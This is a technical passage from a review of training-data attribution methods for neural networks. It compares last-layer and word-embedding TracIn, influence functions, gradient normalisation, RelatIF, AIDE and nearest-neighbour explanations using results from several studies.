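Heo and colleagues compress the gradients further by keeping only the sign of each coordinate and one scale factor per layer. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this shrinks a gradient from 62.4 GB to 115.6 KB. Preparing each example takes about a quarter of a second on one Nvidia B200 chip, so a million examples would take almost three days and 116 GB of storage.

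Retraining a model of that size many times takes too much compute, so Heo and colleagues check their rankings against those from EK-FAC. This is partly justified, because on GPT-2 the versions that agreed better with EK-FAC usually predicted retraining better too. But agreement with EK-FAC cannot reveal EK-FAC's own faults. For example, if EK-FAC listed the same examples for every question, an accurate compression of it would do the same.

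Other recent work reduces the computation that gradient-based attribution needs. The software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) picks the more efficient way to carry out each operation, without approximating further, and lets several attribution methods reuse the same stored gradients. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text encoder to reproduce a larger model's gradient-based rankings, and reports processing examples 18 times faster than the quickest comparable substitute. With tools like these, someone with enough compute for one gradient computation per training example no longer has to stop at the last layer.

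### The cancellation effect

Yeh and colleagues argue that the last layer was a poor choice even when it was the only affordable one. Training examples can pull hard on a weight in opposite directions and leave it almost where it was. The weight then adds large positive and negative amounts to many influence scores, although it contributed little to what the model learned. They call this the cancellation effect and measure it with the cancellation ratio

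$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_c \eta_c\sum_i\lVert\nabla_W L(z_i;\theta_c)\rVert}{\sum_c\lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert},$$

where $c$ runs over checkpoints and $\eta_c$ is the step size. Suppose two examples have gradients of 10 and −9.9 for one weight, and the step size is 1. The pulls add up to 19.9 but the weight moves by only 0.1, so the ratio is 199.

The effect is especially strong for biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. In a small network that sorts news stories into four topics, the ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. To test how much this matters, the researchers removed each test story's strongest proponents, retrained the network, and measured the change in its prediction for the true topic. Leaving the biases out of TracIn increased the average drop from 0.036 to 0.065, although the network had only 102 biases.

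The test was repeated for each layer's weights. If a method works well, removing the proponents it identifies should lower the prediction, and removing the opponents should raise it. The table also shows the average cosine similarity between the gradients of test stories.

| Layer | Gradient cosine | Cancellation ratio | Change without proponents | Change without opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
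| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | – | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

When the last layer was used to identify opponents, removing these supposed opponents made the prediction worse. The first layer did well, but hardly better than all the layers together, so these results are stronger evidence against the late layers than for the first one. We can't tell from them whether cancellation is the cause, because the gradients of different stories also become more alike in the late layers.

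The similarity of 0.23 could itself be a sign of class-level gradients. The last-layer gradient cosine is the cosine of the residuals times the cosine of the representations. Suppose the four topics are equally common and the network spreads its errors evenly over the wrong topics. The residual cosine is then 1 for two stories on the same topic and −1/3 for two on different topics, so the average over all pairs is

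$$\tfrac14\,(s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{different}}),$$

where the two terms are the average representation cosines within and between topics. If representations have no negative entries, this cannot exceed 0.25, and it gets there only if all stories on a topic have representations pointing in the same direction. A figure of 0.23 is close to that limit. Real errors are less even than this, and Yeh and colleagues give no separate figures within and between topics, so the calculation is only suggestive.

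### The same training comment for 39 of 40 test inputs

Their BERT classifier for toxic comments shows the repetition more directly. With last-layer TracIn, one training comment was among the 20 strongest proponents or opponents for 39 of 40 test comments. On average, the top 100 training comments for a test input included 49 of the 100 with the highest loss term, which corresponds to the residual, but only 22 of the 100 most similar to it. In one case, two unrelated test comments had the same top two proponents in reverse order. Both proponents are hostile comments labelled non-toxic, much like the mislabelled deer photograph that ranked first for every antelope in the earlier example.

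But residuals are only part of the problem. Yeh and colleagues kept the residuals in the score but replaced last-layer similarity with TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words. Removing the top proponents then lowered the prediction by 0.067, compared with 0.013 for last-layer TracIn. A better measure of similarity can therefore offset much of the effect of uneven residuals. Word overlap did not help on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and a single "not" can reverse the answer.

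### TracIn in the word embeddings

The method that Yeh and colleagues propose, TracIn-WE, applies TracIn to the word embeddings, the vectors by which a language model represents words at its input. A sentence has a nonzero gradient only for the words it contains, so the score is a sum over the words that two sentences share:

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z_i,z_t)=\sum_{w\in x_i\cap x_t}\nabla_w L(z_i;\theta)\cdot\nabla_w L(z_t;\theta).$$

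Here $\nabla_w$ is the gradient for the embedding of word $w$, and the full method sums the scores over checkpoints. BERT-base has 23 million embedding parameters, but the calculation doesn't use most of them. A version that needs less computation keeps only the ten positions in each sentence with the largest gradients.

The score depends on context as well as on shared words, because the gradients pass back through all the later layers. For the word "not", the product was 0.34 for two sentence pairs that used it in the same sense, but −0.05 when one of them used it in the phrase "not only". Sentences that share no ordinary words can still get a score from the special markers that BERT adds at the start and end of every input.

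The table compares TracIn-WE with last-layer TracIn in the same removal test on BERT, with 30 to 100 test inputs per task. It gives the average change in the prediction for the true class. The MNLI results use the version that needs less compute.

| Task and model | Last layer, without proponents | TracIn-WE, without proponents | Last layer, without opponents | TracIn-WE, without opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
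| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.013 | −0.100 | 0.023 | 0.149 |
| News topics, BERT | −0.021 | −0.166 | 0.028 | 0.130 |
| MNLI, BERT | 0.006 | −0.198 | 0.026 | 0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.001 | −0.030 | 0.003 | 0.033 |

Yeh and colleagues describe this as a gain of 4 to 10 times over existing methods. That is fair for BERT but not for RoBERTa, where last-layer influence functions produced changes of −0.011 and 0.023. The standard deviations were about 0.02, so TracIn-WE's advantage over influence functions could be noise.

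The researchers also tried to correct 40 borderline errors on toxic comments. Removing 50 opponents chosen by the less compute-intensive version of TracIn-WE and retraining corrected an error 73% of the time, compared with 33% for last-layer influence functions. Retraining without removing anything corrected 30%, so removing the opponents chosen by last-layer influence functions made almost no difference.

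The MNLI test alone took 19,800 fine-tuning runs of about 320 minutes each on Google's TPU chips, or roughly 12 years of chip time. Yeh and colleagues did not test models that generate text. They warn that their findings about the last layer may not apply to such models, or to models in which only the last layer is fine-tuned.

### The 2025 reply

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute both the explanation and the choice of layer. They prove that including a weight with high cancellation can help to separate a mislabelled example from a clean one. For example, if the two have gradients of 10 and −10 for a weight, the gradients cancel in training, but the weight still contributes 10 and −10 to their scores for a validation example with a gradient of 1. Their proof shows only that the weight helps for some validation example, and they acknowledge that the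 opposite also happens. The theorem rules out cancellation as a universal reason to drop a weight, but the ratio could still be a useful rule of thumb.

They tested cancellation as a rule of thumb for choosing a layer, using RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, with 20% of the training labels flipped. They averaged each training example's influence over a validation set, removed the lowest-scoring 30%, retrained, and measured accuracy on test data. The correlation between a layer's cancellation ratio and this accuracy was between −0.3 and 0.3 in the three models for which they report it. In Llama, the output layer had almost as little cancellation as the embeddings, yet it was the worst choice for filtering.

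The next table shows how often TracIn scores from each part of a model beat those from other parts in paired comparisons.

| Part of the model | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| First quarter of attention layers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
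| Fourth quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Output layer | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Despite the paper's title, the first layer beat the last in all four models in the table. But the early or middle attention layers did better than the first layer in the three newer models, which contradicts the claim that the first layer is best. The Llama figures are weak evidence, since none of these averaged scores beat removing examples at random. The best choice of layer also depends on the method. For DataInf, a faster approximation of influence functions, the last quarter of the attention layers worked best in RoBERTa.

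### Averages and votes

Vitel and Chhabra also show that the last layer's poor results depend partly on how they combine scores across validation examples. In an average, a few validation examples with very large scores can outweigh the rest. Their Rank method instead ranks the training examples by influence for each validation example, then adds up each training example's positions. In their Vote method, for each correctly classified validation example, the training example with the lowest influence gets $k$ votes, the next gets $k-1$, and so on. They then remove the examples with the most votes from the training set.

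With averaging, TracIn scores from Mistral's output layer led to 74.1% accuracy on the sentiment task SST-2, worse than the 80.8% from random removal. Voting raised the accuracy to 90.3%, but it made results worse for the gradient cosine on Mistral.

Each validation example's last-layer scores are all multiplied by its residual, so badly fitted examples dominate an average. Voting limits the influence of each example, which plausibly explains the improvement. But voting does not help explain a single prediction. With one test input and one layer, it keeps the order of the original scores, so if the top training examples were the same for every input of a class, they would still be the same.

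To avoid retraining, Vitel and Chhabra propose the Noise Detection Rate, the share of mislabelled examples that fall in the lowest-scoring 30%. Its correlation with accuracy after retraining was 0.4 to 0.7 with averaging. With voting, the correlation reached 0.9 for DataInf on Mistral but was 0.2 for the gradient cosine on Llama. The measure requires knowing which labels are wrong, so it suits experiments with planted errors better than ordinary datasets.

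### Do the two studies conflict?

The two papers disagree about cancellation, but their results on layers are easier to reconcile because they measure different things. Yeh and colleagues remove examples chosen for one test input and check the prediction for that input. Vitel and Chhabra average influence scores over a validation set to produce a single global ranking, and check accuracy on the whole test set. A layer could work well for finding bad labels and poorly for explaining an individual prediction, or the reverse.

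The two studies also trained their models differently. Vitel and Chhabra froze the word embeddings and fine-tuned small modules added to the attention layers. Their embedding gradients therefore describe changes that training never made, which may have worsened the first layer's results. Yeh and colleagues let the embeddings change in their main experiments. When they froze the embeddings for a separate test on training comments with little word overlap, TracIn-WE still did better than last-layer methods, but its effects were much smaller.

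Vitel and Chhabra also check whether the highest-ranked training examples come from the same category as the test input, such as the same type of grammar or maths problem. The best results again come mostly from the middle and later attention layers, and results decline in the last ones. This experiment does not test instance-level rankings either, because a method could get a perfect score by returning the same list for every test input in a category.

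### How far the class-level problem extends

Moving to an earlier layer does not remove the residual. By the chain rule, the gradient in any layer $\ell$ is $J_\ell(x)^{\top}r$, where $J_\ell(x)$ holds the slopes of the class scores with respect to that layer's weights. The dot product for that layer is therefore

$$r_i^{\top}\,J_\ell(x_i)\,J_\ell(x_t)^{\top}\,r_t.$$

A badly fitted training example has an advantage in every layer, but the middle of the formula, which measures similarity, changes from layer to layer. In the earlier example, the mislabelled photograph C ranked first because its residual was 90 times as large as that of the antelope photograph A, while A was only 3.3 times as similar to the test photograph. If most gradients in an early layer are nearly perpendicular, A's similarity might be 0.5 and C's 0.005. A would then be 100 times as similar as C, enough to rank just ahead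 of it.

Another advantage of TracIn-WE is that the words that matter can differ between test inputs. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, one training comment is an opponent of two toxic test comments. The word "lazy" accounts for most of its score for one test comment, and "end" accounts for most of its score for the other.

Using more layers may not be enough by itself, since Yolcu and colleagues found heavily concentrated scores even when the gradient dot product covered all the layers. This concentration does not prove that the lists repeated.

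The evidence that gradient scores explain the class and not the instance is therefore strongest for scores from the last layer of a classifier. Earlier layers can weaken this effect by separating examples better, and the removal tests on BERT suggest that they often do. Neither study counted how often the same training examples recur in lists from earlier layers, so we don't know how much of the repetition remains there.

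## Can a test show the problem, and does normalising the gradient cure it?

Two tests can show whether an attribution method explains only the class. One checks whether the top training example matches the test input in a way the labels do not record. The other counts how many different training examples the method returns across many test inputs. Scaling every gradient to length one improves results on both tests for small models. In the last layer, however, it does so by turning the gradient score into a measure of similarity.

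### Four tests

The model randomisation test checks whether a score depends on the model. We rank the training examples for a test input using a trained network, rank them again using a network with random weights, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which should be close to zero. Similarity between raw pixels fails the test because the two rankings are identical.

Hanawa and colleagues borrowed that test from research on saliency maps and added two of their own. In the identical class test, a method passes for a test input if the highest-scoring training example has the class that the model predicted. In the identical subclass test, researchers split the original classes at random into two groups and train a network to tell the groups apart. Suppose antelopes and trucks are both in group A. The network never sees the label "antelope", but a method passes for a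 test antelope only if the highest-scoring training example is another antelope, not a truck. The subclass test uses only inputs that the network classifies correctly.

The fourth test, top-k cardinality, counts how many different training examples appear in the top $k$ places across all the lists. For the four antelope and zebra photographs in the table of invented lists, the top-three count is 3 for the global ranking, 6 for the class-level ranking and 12 for the instance-level ranking. Sarvmaili and colleagues' coverage is this count divided by the total number of places. The open-source toolkit *quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024), built for evaluating attribution methods, now offers top-k cardinality as a ready-made benchmark.

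The next table shows what each kind of ranking would score with ten equally common classes. The counts are based on 1,000 test inputs, three places per list and 50,000 training examples.

| Ranking | Class test | Subclass test, ten classes merged into two | Different examples in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Class-level, headed by an example of the right class | 1.0 | 0.2 | 30 |
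| Instance-level, at best | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3,000 |
| Random for each test input | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 2,900 |

A class-level method has only one top example for each of the two merged classes. Those two examples can match two of the ten original classes, so the method scores 0.2 on the subclass test. Yolcu and colleagues correctly give 0.1 as the expected score of a random method, but a method has to beat 0.2 before we can say that it finds more than the class.

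The model randomisation test cannot distinguish the rows of the table, since even a global ranking by gradient size changes when the weights change. The class test cannot distinguish class-level from instance-level rankings. The subclass test can, but a method with one fixed list for each original class would still get a perfect score. The count would detect that method, but random lists score almost as well on the count as the best possible method, so we need both the subclass test and the count.

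### Results on small models

Hanawa and colleagues ran the first three tests on six datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, two sets of short texts (TREC and AG News) and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). They used logistic regression and small neural networks, repeated each experiment ten times, and sampled 500 test inputs each time. The table gives the average share of test inputs that passed.

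| Score | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Dot product of representations | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Cosine of representations | 0.888 | 0.636 |

All of these passed the model randomisation test except the dot product of representations, whose rankings on Vehicle had a correlation of 0.85 with those from a random network. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine.

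The gradient cosine's lead in the subclass test shrinks when only neural networks are compared. Its average covers six logistic regression models as well as the seven neural networks, while the averages for representations cover only the networks, because logistic regression has no hidden layers. On the networks alone, the gradient cosine averages 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the cosine of last-layer representations. The cosine over all the hidden layers together does slightly better, at 0.74, but Hanawa and colleagues rejected it because its rankings on MNIST had a correlation of 0.78 with those from a random network.

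Averages also obscure the difference between global and class-level rankings, because the expected scores for these rankings depend on the number of classes. The next table compares the subclass results with those expected scores. It leaves out TREC, whose question categories differ greatly in size.

| Network | Expected if global | Influence functions | Expected if class-level | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
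|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.10 | – | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| AG News, LSTM | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Vehicle, multilayer perceptron | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Segment, multilayer perceptron | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

Influence functions score close to what a global ranking would. They also did so on the class test, scoring 0.09 and 0.10 on the ten-class CNNs for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where a class-level method would have scored 1.0. They failed because the same extreme training images came first for test images of every class. These results support a more serious criticism than Amin and Khanna's, since the lists did not even explain the class.

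The criticism applies better to the gradient dot product. Outside MNIST, its subclass scores are close to those of a ranking based only on class. With logistic regression, which is equivalent to a last layer without the rest of the network, it scored 1.00 on the CIFAR-10 class test and 0.21 on the subclass test. The networks' scores used gradients from every layer, so the weakness is not confined to the last layer.

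However, a match with the expected score is not proof, because a method that picked a different random example of the right class for each test input would also score 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Counting how many different examples the method picked would settle this, but Hanawa and colleagues report only that some training images ranked first repeatedly.

### How long gradients dominate

Hanawa and colleagues explain the failures by the length of the gradients. The gradient dot product and influence functions are both dot products of two vectors, $u_i$ for the training example and $u_t$ for the test input. For the gradient dot product, $u$ is the gradient itself, and for influence functions it is $H^{-1/2}$ times the gradient. Suppose $z_i$ is a training example we would like to see and $z_j$ is an unwanted one. Then $z_j$ is certain to outrank $z_i$ if

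$$\lVert u_i\rVert<\lVert u_j\rVert\cos(u_t,u_j).$$

This condition does not depend on the direction of $u_i$. If $u_j$ is 50 times as long as $u_i$, a cosine just above 0.02 between $u_j$ and $u_t$ is enough to rank $z_j$ above $z_i$, even if $u_i$ points in exactly the same direction as $u_t$.

On the CIFAR-10 CNN, few training images had very long vectors, but influence functions and the gradient dot product selected almost only those images. For influence functions, the squared length of $u_i$ is the example's self-influence, a score used to find wrong labels. The examples that rank highest in a search for wrong labels are therefore also the most likely to rank highest as explanations.

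Dividing by length should solve the problem if length is the only cause. Hanawa and colleagues tried this with influence functions, the gradient dot product and the Fisher kernel, which replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix describes how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each parameter. The table shows class test scores before and after normalising.

| Score | CIFAR-10, CNN | CIFAR-10, logistic regression | AG News, LSTM |
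|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.24 → 1.00 |
| Fisher kernel | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.32 → 0.95 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.71 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.76 → 1.00 |

Normalisation fixed influence functions on AG News but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, so gradient length cannot be the only fault on CIFAR-10. The logistic regression results suggest that the inverse Hessian calculation is also at fault. In logistic regression, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix if the Fisher matrix uses the model's own predicted probabilities, yet the normalised scores were 0.13 with the Hessian and 0.99 with the Fisher matrix. Damping or another computational detail must have made a large difference. The very low CIFAR-10 scores are therefore weak evidence against influence functions as a method.

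### The gradient cosine in the last layer

The last-layer gradient is the matrix $rf^{\top}$, and its length is $\lVert r\rVert\lVert f\rVert$. Dividing the dot product of two such gradients by their lengths gives

$$\mathrm{GC}(z_i,z_t)=\frac{(r_i^{\top}r_t)\,(f_i^{\top}f_t)}{\lVert r_i\rVert\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert r_t\rVert\lVert f_t\rVert}=\cos(r_i,r_t)\,\cos(f_i,f_t).$$

With two classes, every residual has the form $(q,-q)$, so two residuals point either in the same direction or in opposite directions. The formula becomes

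$$\mathrm{GC}(z_i,z_t)=\begin{cases}\;\;\,\cos(f_i,f_t)&\text{if the labels match,}\\-\cos(f_i,f_t)&\text{if they differ.}\end{cases}$$

The residuals now affect only the sign. If all the cosines between representations are positive, the list consists of the training examples with the test input's label, in order of similarity. In the earlier example, the gradient score put the mislabelled photograph C first for both test photographs. If the representations all have length one, the gradient cosine ranks the photographs A, B, C for test 1 and B, A, C for test 2, as similarity does. Normalising the last-layer gradient of a two-class model therefore gives a similarity-based method with a filter for the label.

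With more classes, the directions of the residuals still have a limited effect. The cosine of two residuals is between 0.5 and 1 if the labels match and at most 0.5 if they differ. It reaches 0.5 for different labels when the network confidently mistakes both examples for the same third class, for example when it classifies an antelope and a zebra as deer. A training example can therefore gain at most a factor of two over another with the same label, however badly the network fits it.

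These limits also give the gradient cosine a built-in advantage in the class test. Hanawa and colleagues pair each test input with its predicted label, so among training examples with equally similar representations, one from the predicted class never ranks below one from another class. Its average of 0.996 is high, but any similarity measure would score perfectly if we discarded every training example outside the predicted class.

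The subclass test is more informative. When Hanawa and colleagues ranked training examples by the cosine of the residuals alone, the results were no better than chance, so the information about subclasses must come from the rest of the gradient. On the CIFAR-10 CNN, the gradient cosine scored 0.43 and the cosine of last-layer representations scored 0.33. Since the test has two classes, the last-layer part of the gradient can add only the label filter to the representation cosine, and any further gain must come from earlier layers.

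A low subclass score can also result from the network rather than the attribution method. Hanawa and colleagues plotted the hidden representations of their merged-class networks and found fairly clear clusters for the original classes on MNIST and TREC, but only vague ones on CIFAR-10 and AG News. Training a network to put antelopes and trucks in one class does little to make it represent them differently, and an attribution method cannot recover a difference that the network has discarded.

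### RelatIF

*RelatIF* derives a similar normalisation from the definition of influence. An ordinary influence score compares training examples by giving each one the same small change in weight. RelatIF lets the change in weight differ between examples but allows each to alter the model by at most a fixed amount $\delta$. It then ranks the examples by how much each can move the prediction within that limit.

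Changing the weight of $z_i$ by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$. If the parameters may move no further than $\delta$, the largest change in weight is $\delta/\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta)\rVert$. Multiplying it by the influence score and dropping the constant $\delta$ gives

$$\frac{|\mathrm{IF}(z_i,z_t)|}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta)\rVert}.$$

Another version limits the expected squared change in the loss and divides by $\sqrt{\mathrm{IF}(z_i,z_i)}$, the square root of the self-influence. Hanawa and colleagues tested this version as the normalised influence function. In a two-class last layer, the size of the training residual cancels in both versions because it appears in the numerator and the denominator.

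*RelatIF* also reports the counts that Hanawa and colleagues do not. It finds the top training example for each of 10,000 test images, then counts the distinct examples and averages the probabilities that the model gave to their labels. The last row gives the count we would expect if the examples were chosen at random.

| Method | MNIST, logistic regression: different examples | Mean probability | CIFAR-10, CNN: different examples | Mean probability |
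|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 2,704 | 0.17 | 2,279 | 0.43 |
| RelatIF, limit on parameters | 8,582 | 0.93 | 8,264 | 0.92 |
| RelatIF, limit on loss | 8,776 | 0.94 | 8,336 | 0.93 |
| Random | about 9,200 | – | about 9,100 | – |

RelatIF returned more than three times as many different examples, and the model fitted them much better. But influence functions also returned far more than the ten examples that a class-level ranking would. This is evidence against the strongest form of the claim that influence scores explain the class and not the instance, especially for logistic regression, whose gradient has the same form as that of a last layer. But a count doesn't show how evenly the examples are spread. A few could come first in thousands of lists while most of the 2,704 appear only once, and *RelatIF* does show one badly fitted digit in first place for several test images.

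The change can be seen in the last layer of a network that guesses the language of a surname. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the six most influential training examples were all Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai. RelatIF returned Gasyukov, Haryukov and four other names ending in "kov". Both lists would pass the class test, since all 12 names have the label "Russian", but only the names from RelatIF have an obvious connection to Vasyukov.

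RelatIF mostly selects different examples from those a nearest-neighbour search would find. On MNIST, 26 to 35% of its top examples were also among the test image's nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, and on CIFAR-10 only 2.6 to 5.6% were.

### AIDE

In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) object that RelatIF can hide useful outliers. If a test message could be either spam or genuine, an equally ambiguous training message may be the best explanation, because it shows how the labellers handled such cases. *AIDE* therefore keeps the ordinary influence score and uses similarity to decide which outliers are relevant.

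AIDE first sorts the training examples into four groups, according to whether their influence is positive or negative and whether their label matches the test input's. It then discards every example whose influence is not extreme. For positive scores, the cut-off is the upper quartile plus three times the distance between the quartiles. From what remains in each group, it selects a small set $E$ that maximises

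$$\sum_{z_i\in E}\big(\alpha\,|\mathrm{IF}(z_i,z_t)|+\beta\,\cos(f_i,f_t)\big)+\gamma\,D(E),$$

where $D(E)$ is one minus the average similarity between the examples in the set. Nematov and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, $\beta$ to 0.8 and $\gamma$ to 0.5, so similarity counts for more than influence. Which groups the user sees depends on the purpose. For a correct prediction, AIDE shows only examples with positive influence, and for a wrong one it shows all four groups.

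This arrangement suits someone investigating an error, but it only partly addresses class-level lists, because AIDE applies the influence filter before it considers similarity. In the earlier example, a filter for extreme scores could keep C and remove A and B, however similar they are to the test photograph. If ten photographs like C pass the filter for every antelope, similarity can reorder them but not add others. The diversity term doesn't help either, because it compares examples within one list, and a varied list could still be the same for every test input.

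Nematov and colleagues also prove that, in a two-class classifier, swapping the test input's label multiplies all its influence scores by the same negative number. If the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9, for example, the scores for the true label are −0.11 times those for the wrong one. Explaining the wrong label therefore reverses the ranking of training examples but adds no information.

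Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, instead score a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about the test input without them. Being hard to fit does not by itself raise a mislabelled example's score. For single examples, their scores agree with classical influence scores, but for sets, the scores are higher when the examples are varied.

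### Plausible examples and influential ones

The class and subclass tests give high scores to explanations that look sensible. Hanawa and colleagues present these tests as minimum requirements for plausibility and use only the model randomisation test to check whether a score reflects the model. They argue that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and that a user who is shown a frog as the reason for classifying a cat as an animal may conclude that the model is wrong. This is a good reason not to show that user the frog, but the frog may still have affected the prediction more than any cat did.

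A method can also do well on both tests without using the model. On MNIST, the cosine of raw pixels scored 0.94 on the class test and 0.95 on the subclass test, far above influence functions. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem with image generators. For a generated picture of a skateboarder, every method ranked training images of skateboarding highest, including image encoders that had no access to the generator. But the encoders were relatively weak at finding images whose removal would change the output.

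The count of different examples can also mislead, because an accurate method will get a low count if the true leave-one-out effects barely differ within a class. quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* accordingly lists both model randomisation and the overlap between lists as heuristics, and reserves the term "ground truth" for comparisons with retraining. But retraining takes a lot of compute and its results are noisy, so these tests are still useful for checking whether a list is specific to the test input, though they cannot establish that it is accurate.

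Normalising discards part of the real influence. In the worked example, a training step on photograph C would help test 1 far more than a step on A, yet the gradient cosine ranks C last. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that the gradient cosine predicts the effects of further training less well than the dot product does.

*RelatIF* measures the drawback directly. For each of 100 MNIST digits, it removes the top training example and retrains a logistic regression model with the same random seed. The table shows the average changes.

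| How they chose the example | Rise in test loss | Change in parameters | Change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, limit on parameters | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| RelatIF, limit on loss | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

RelatIF's examples had about four-fifths as much effect on the test digit as those chosen by the ordinary scores, and disturbed the rest of the model only about a tenth as much. The standard errors of the test losses are between 0.0023 and 0.0028, so the true disturbance could be close to zero or considerably larger than measured. The trade-off seems reasonable for explaining one prediction. The ordinary scores would be better for cleaning a dataset, and *RelatIF* suggests that a data scientist may want to see both lists.

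### Larger models

Hanawa and colleagues left influence functions out of the experiment on their largest network, MobileNetV2 (2.2 million parameters), because the computation took too long. Their results for influence functions come from models with at most 31,000 parameters. Yolcu and colleagues later ran the class and subclass tests on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, but to save computation they calculated influence functions only in its last layer.

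Language-model researchers have widely adopted normalisation. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) scales gradients to length one because training texts with unusually large gradients otherwise appear among the top examples for many different queries. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) replaces TracIn's dot product with a cosine for the same reason. Large gradients need not come from wrong labels. According to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), the data-selection method LESS uses the cosine to prevent long answers from dominating. These choices suggest that gradient length is still a problem in large models, but they don't show how specific the lists of top examples become after normalisation.

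Normalising also cannot remove a direction that all the gradients share. Suppose each gradient in a class has a common part of length 1 and a private part perpendicular to everything else. If the private parts of three training examples have lengths 0.5, 1 and 2, their cosines with any test gradient from the class are in the ratio 0.89 to 0.71 to 0.45. Every test input in the class still gets the same ranking, but the most typical example now comes first instead of the worst fitted one. RelatIF's high counts show that this did not happen much in its small models.

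This could be a bigger problem when many queries follow the same template. Before computing the cosine, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* therefore also reduces the weight of the gradient components that are large across a task's queries, about 1,000 of 65,000.

*Under the Influence* has the closest equivalent to the subclass test for language models. It trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, using controlled splits of the data, and checked whether the most influential texts had the grammatical or factual property behind an output. These texts were relevant on average but did not always have the property, and the share that were relevant differed between grammar and facts.

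## What do similarity-based methods put in its place?

Similarity-based methods ignore how badly the network fits a training example, so they can list different training examples for different test inputs of the same class. This only works if whatever the method compares still varies within the class. Representations usually vary, even late in training, but predictions often don't.

### Dropping the residual

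In *On the Support Vector Effect in DNNs*, Amin and Khanna propose dropping the residual from last-layer scores and keeping only the similarity. This change would move the mislabelled photograph C from first place to last.

Similarity-based explanations also argue by analogy. Seldon's *Similarity*, a documentation page for the software library Alibi Explain, describes the reasoning as "this X is a Y because a similar X′ is a Y". This reasoning doesn't require the similar example to have changed the model, and the library will rank examples that the model never trained on if a user supplies them.

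Measuring similarity in the last layer takes very little computation. Comparing the 512-number representation of one test image with those of 50,000 training images takes about 26 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with the classifier. To check this for text, Pezeshkpour and colleagues also rank training examples using sentence-BERT, a general-purpose text encoder not fine-tuned on the task. If this ranking agrees with the one from the classifier's representations, we can see from the neighbours which sentences resemble each other, but little about what the classifier learned.

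### Neighbours in a chosen layer

*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) presents EBE-DNN, a method that predicts a test input's label from its nearest neighbours in the training set. It finds the $k$ training examples with the highest cosine similarity to the test input in a chosen layer, gives each a weight of $1/k$, and predicts the most common label. If eight of ten neighbours are automobiles and two are trucks, the weights add up to 0.8 for automobile and 0.2 for truck, so the method predicts automobile, and the user can see the entire basis for that prediction by looking at the ten images.

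EBE-DNN was tested with each of the 20 convolutional layers of a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate as the network when it used layer 16 or 19, but much less accurate with layer 15. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), the middle layers gave the highest accuracy, sometimes above the network's own. The number of neighbours affected accuracy much less than the choice of layer.

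The weights explain the neighbours' vote exactly, but the network computes its prediction differently. The vote and the network can disagree even when they are similarly accurate, because two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can give different answers on up to 20% of inputs. On those inputs, the ten pictures explain a prediction that the network didn't make.

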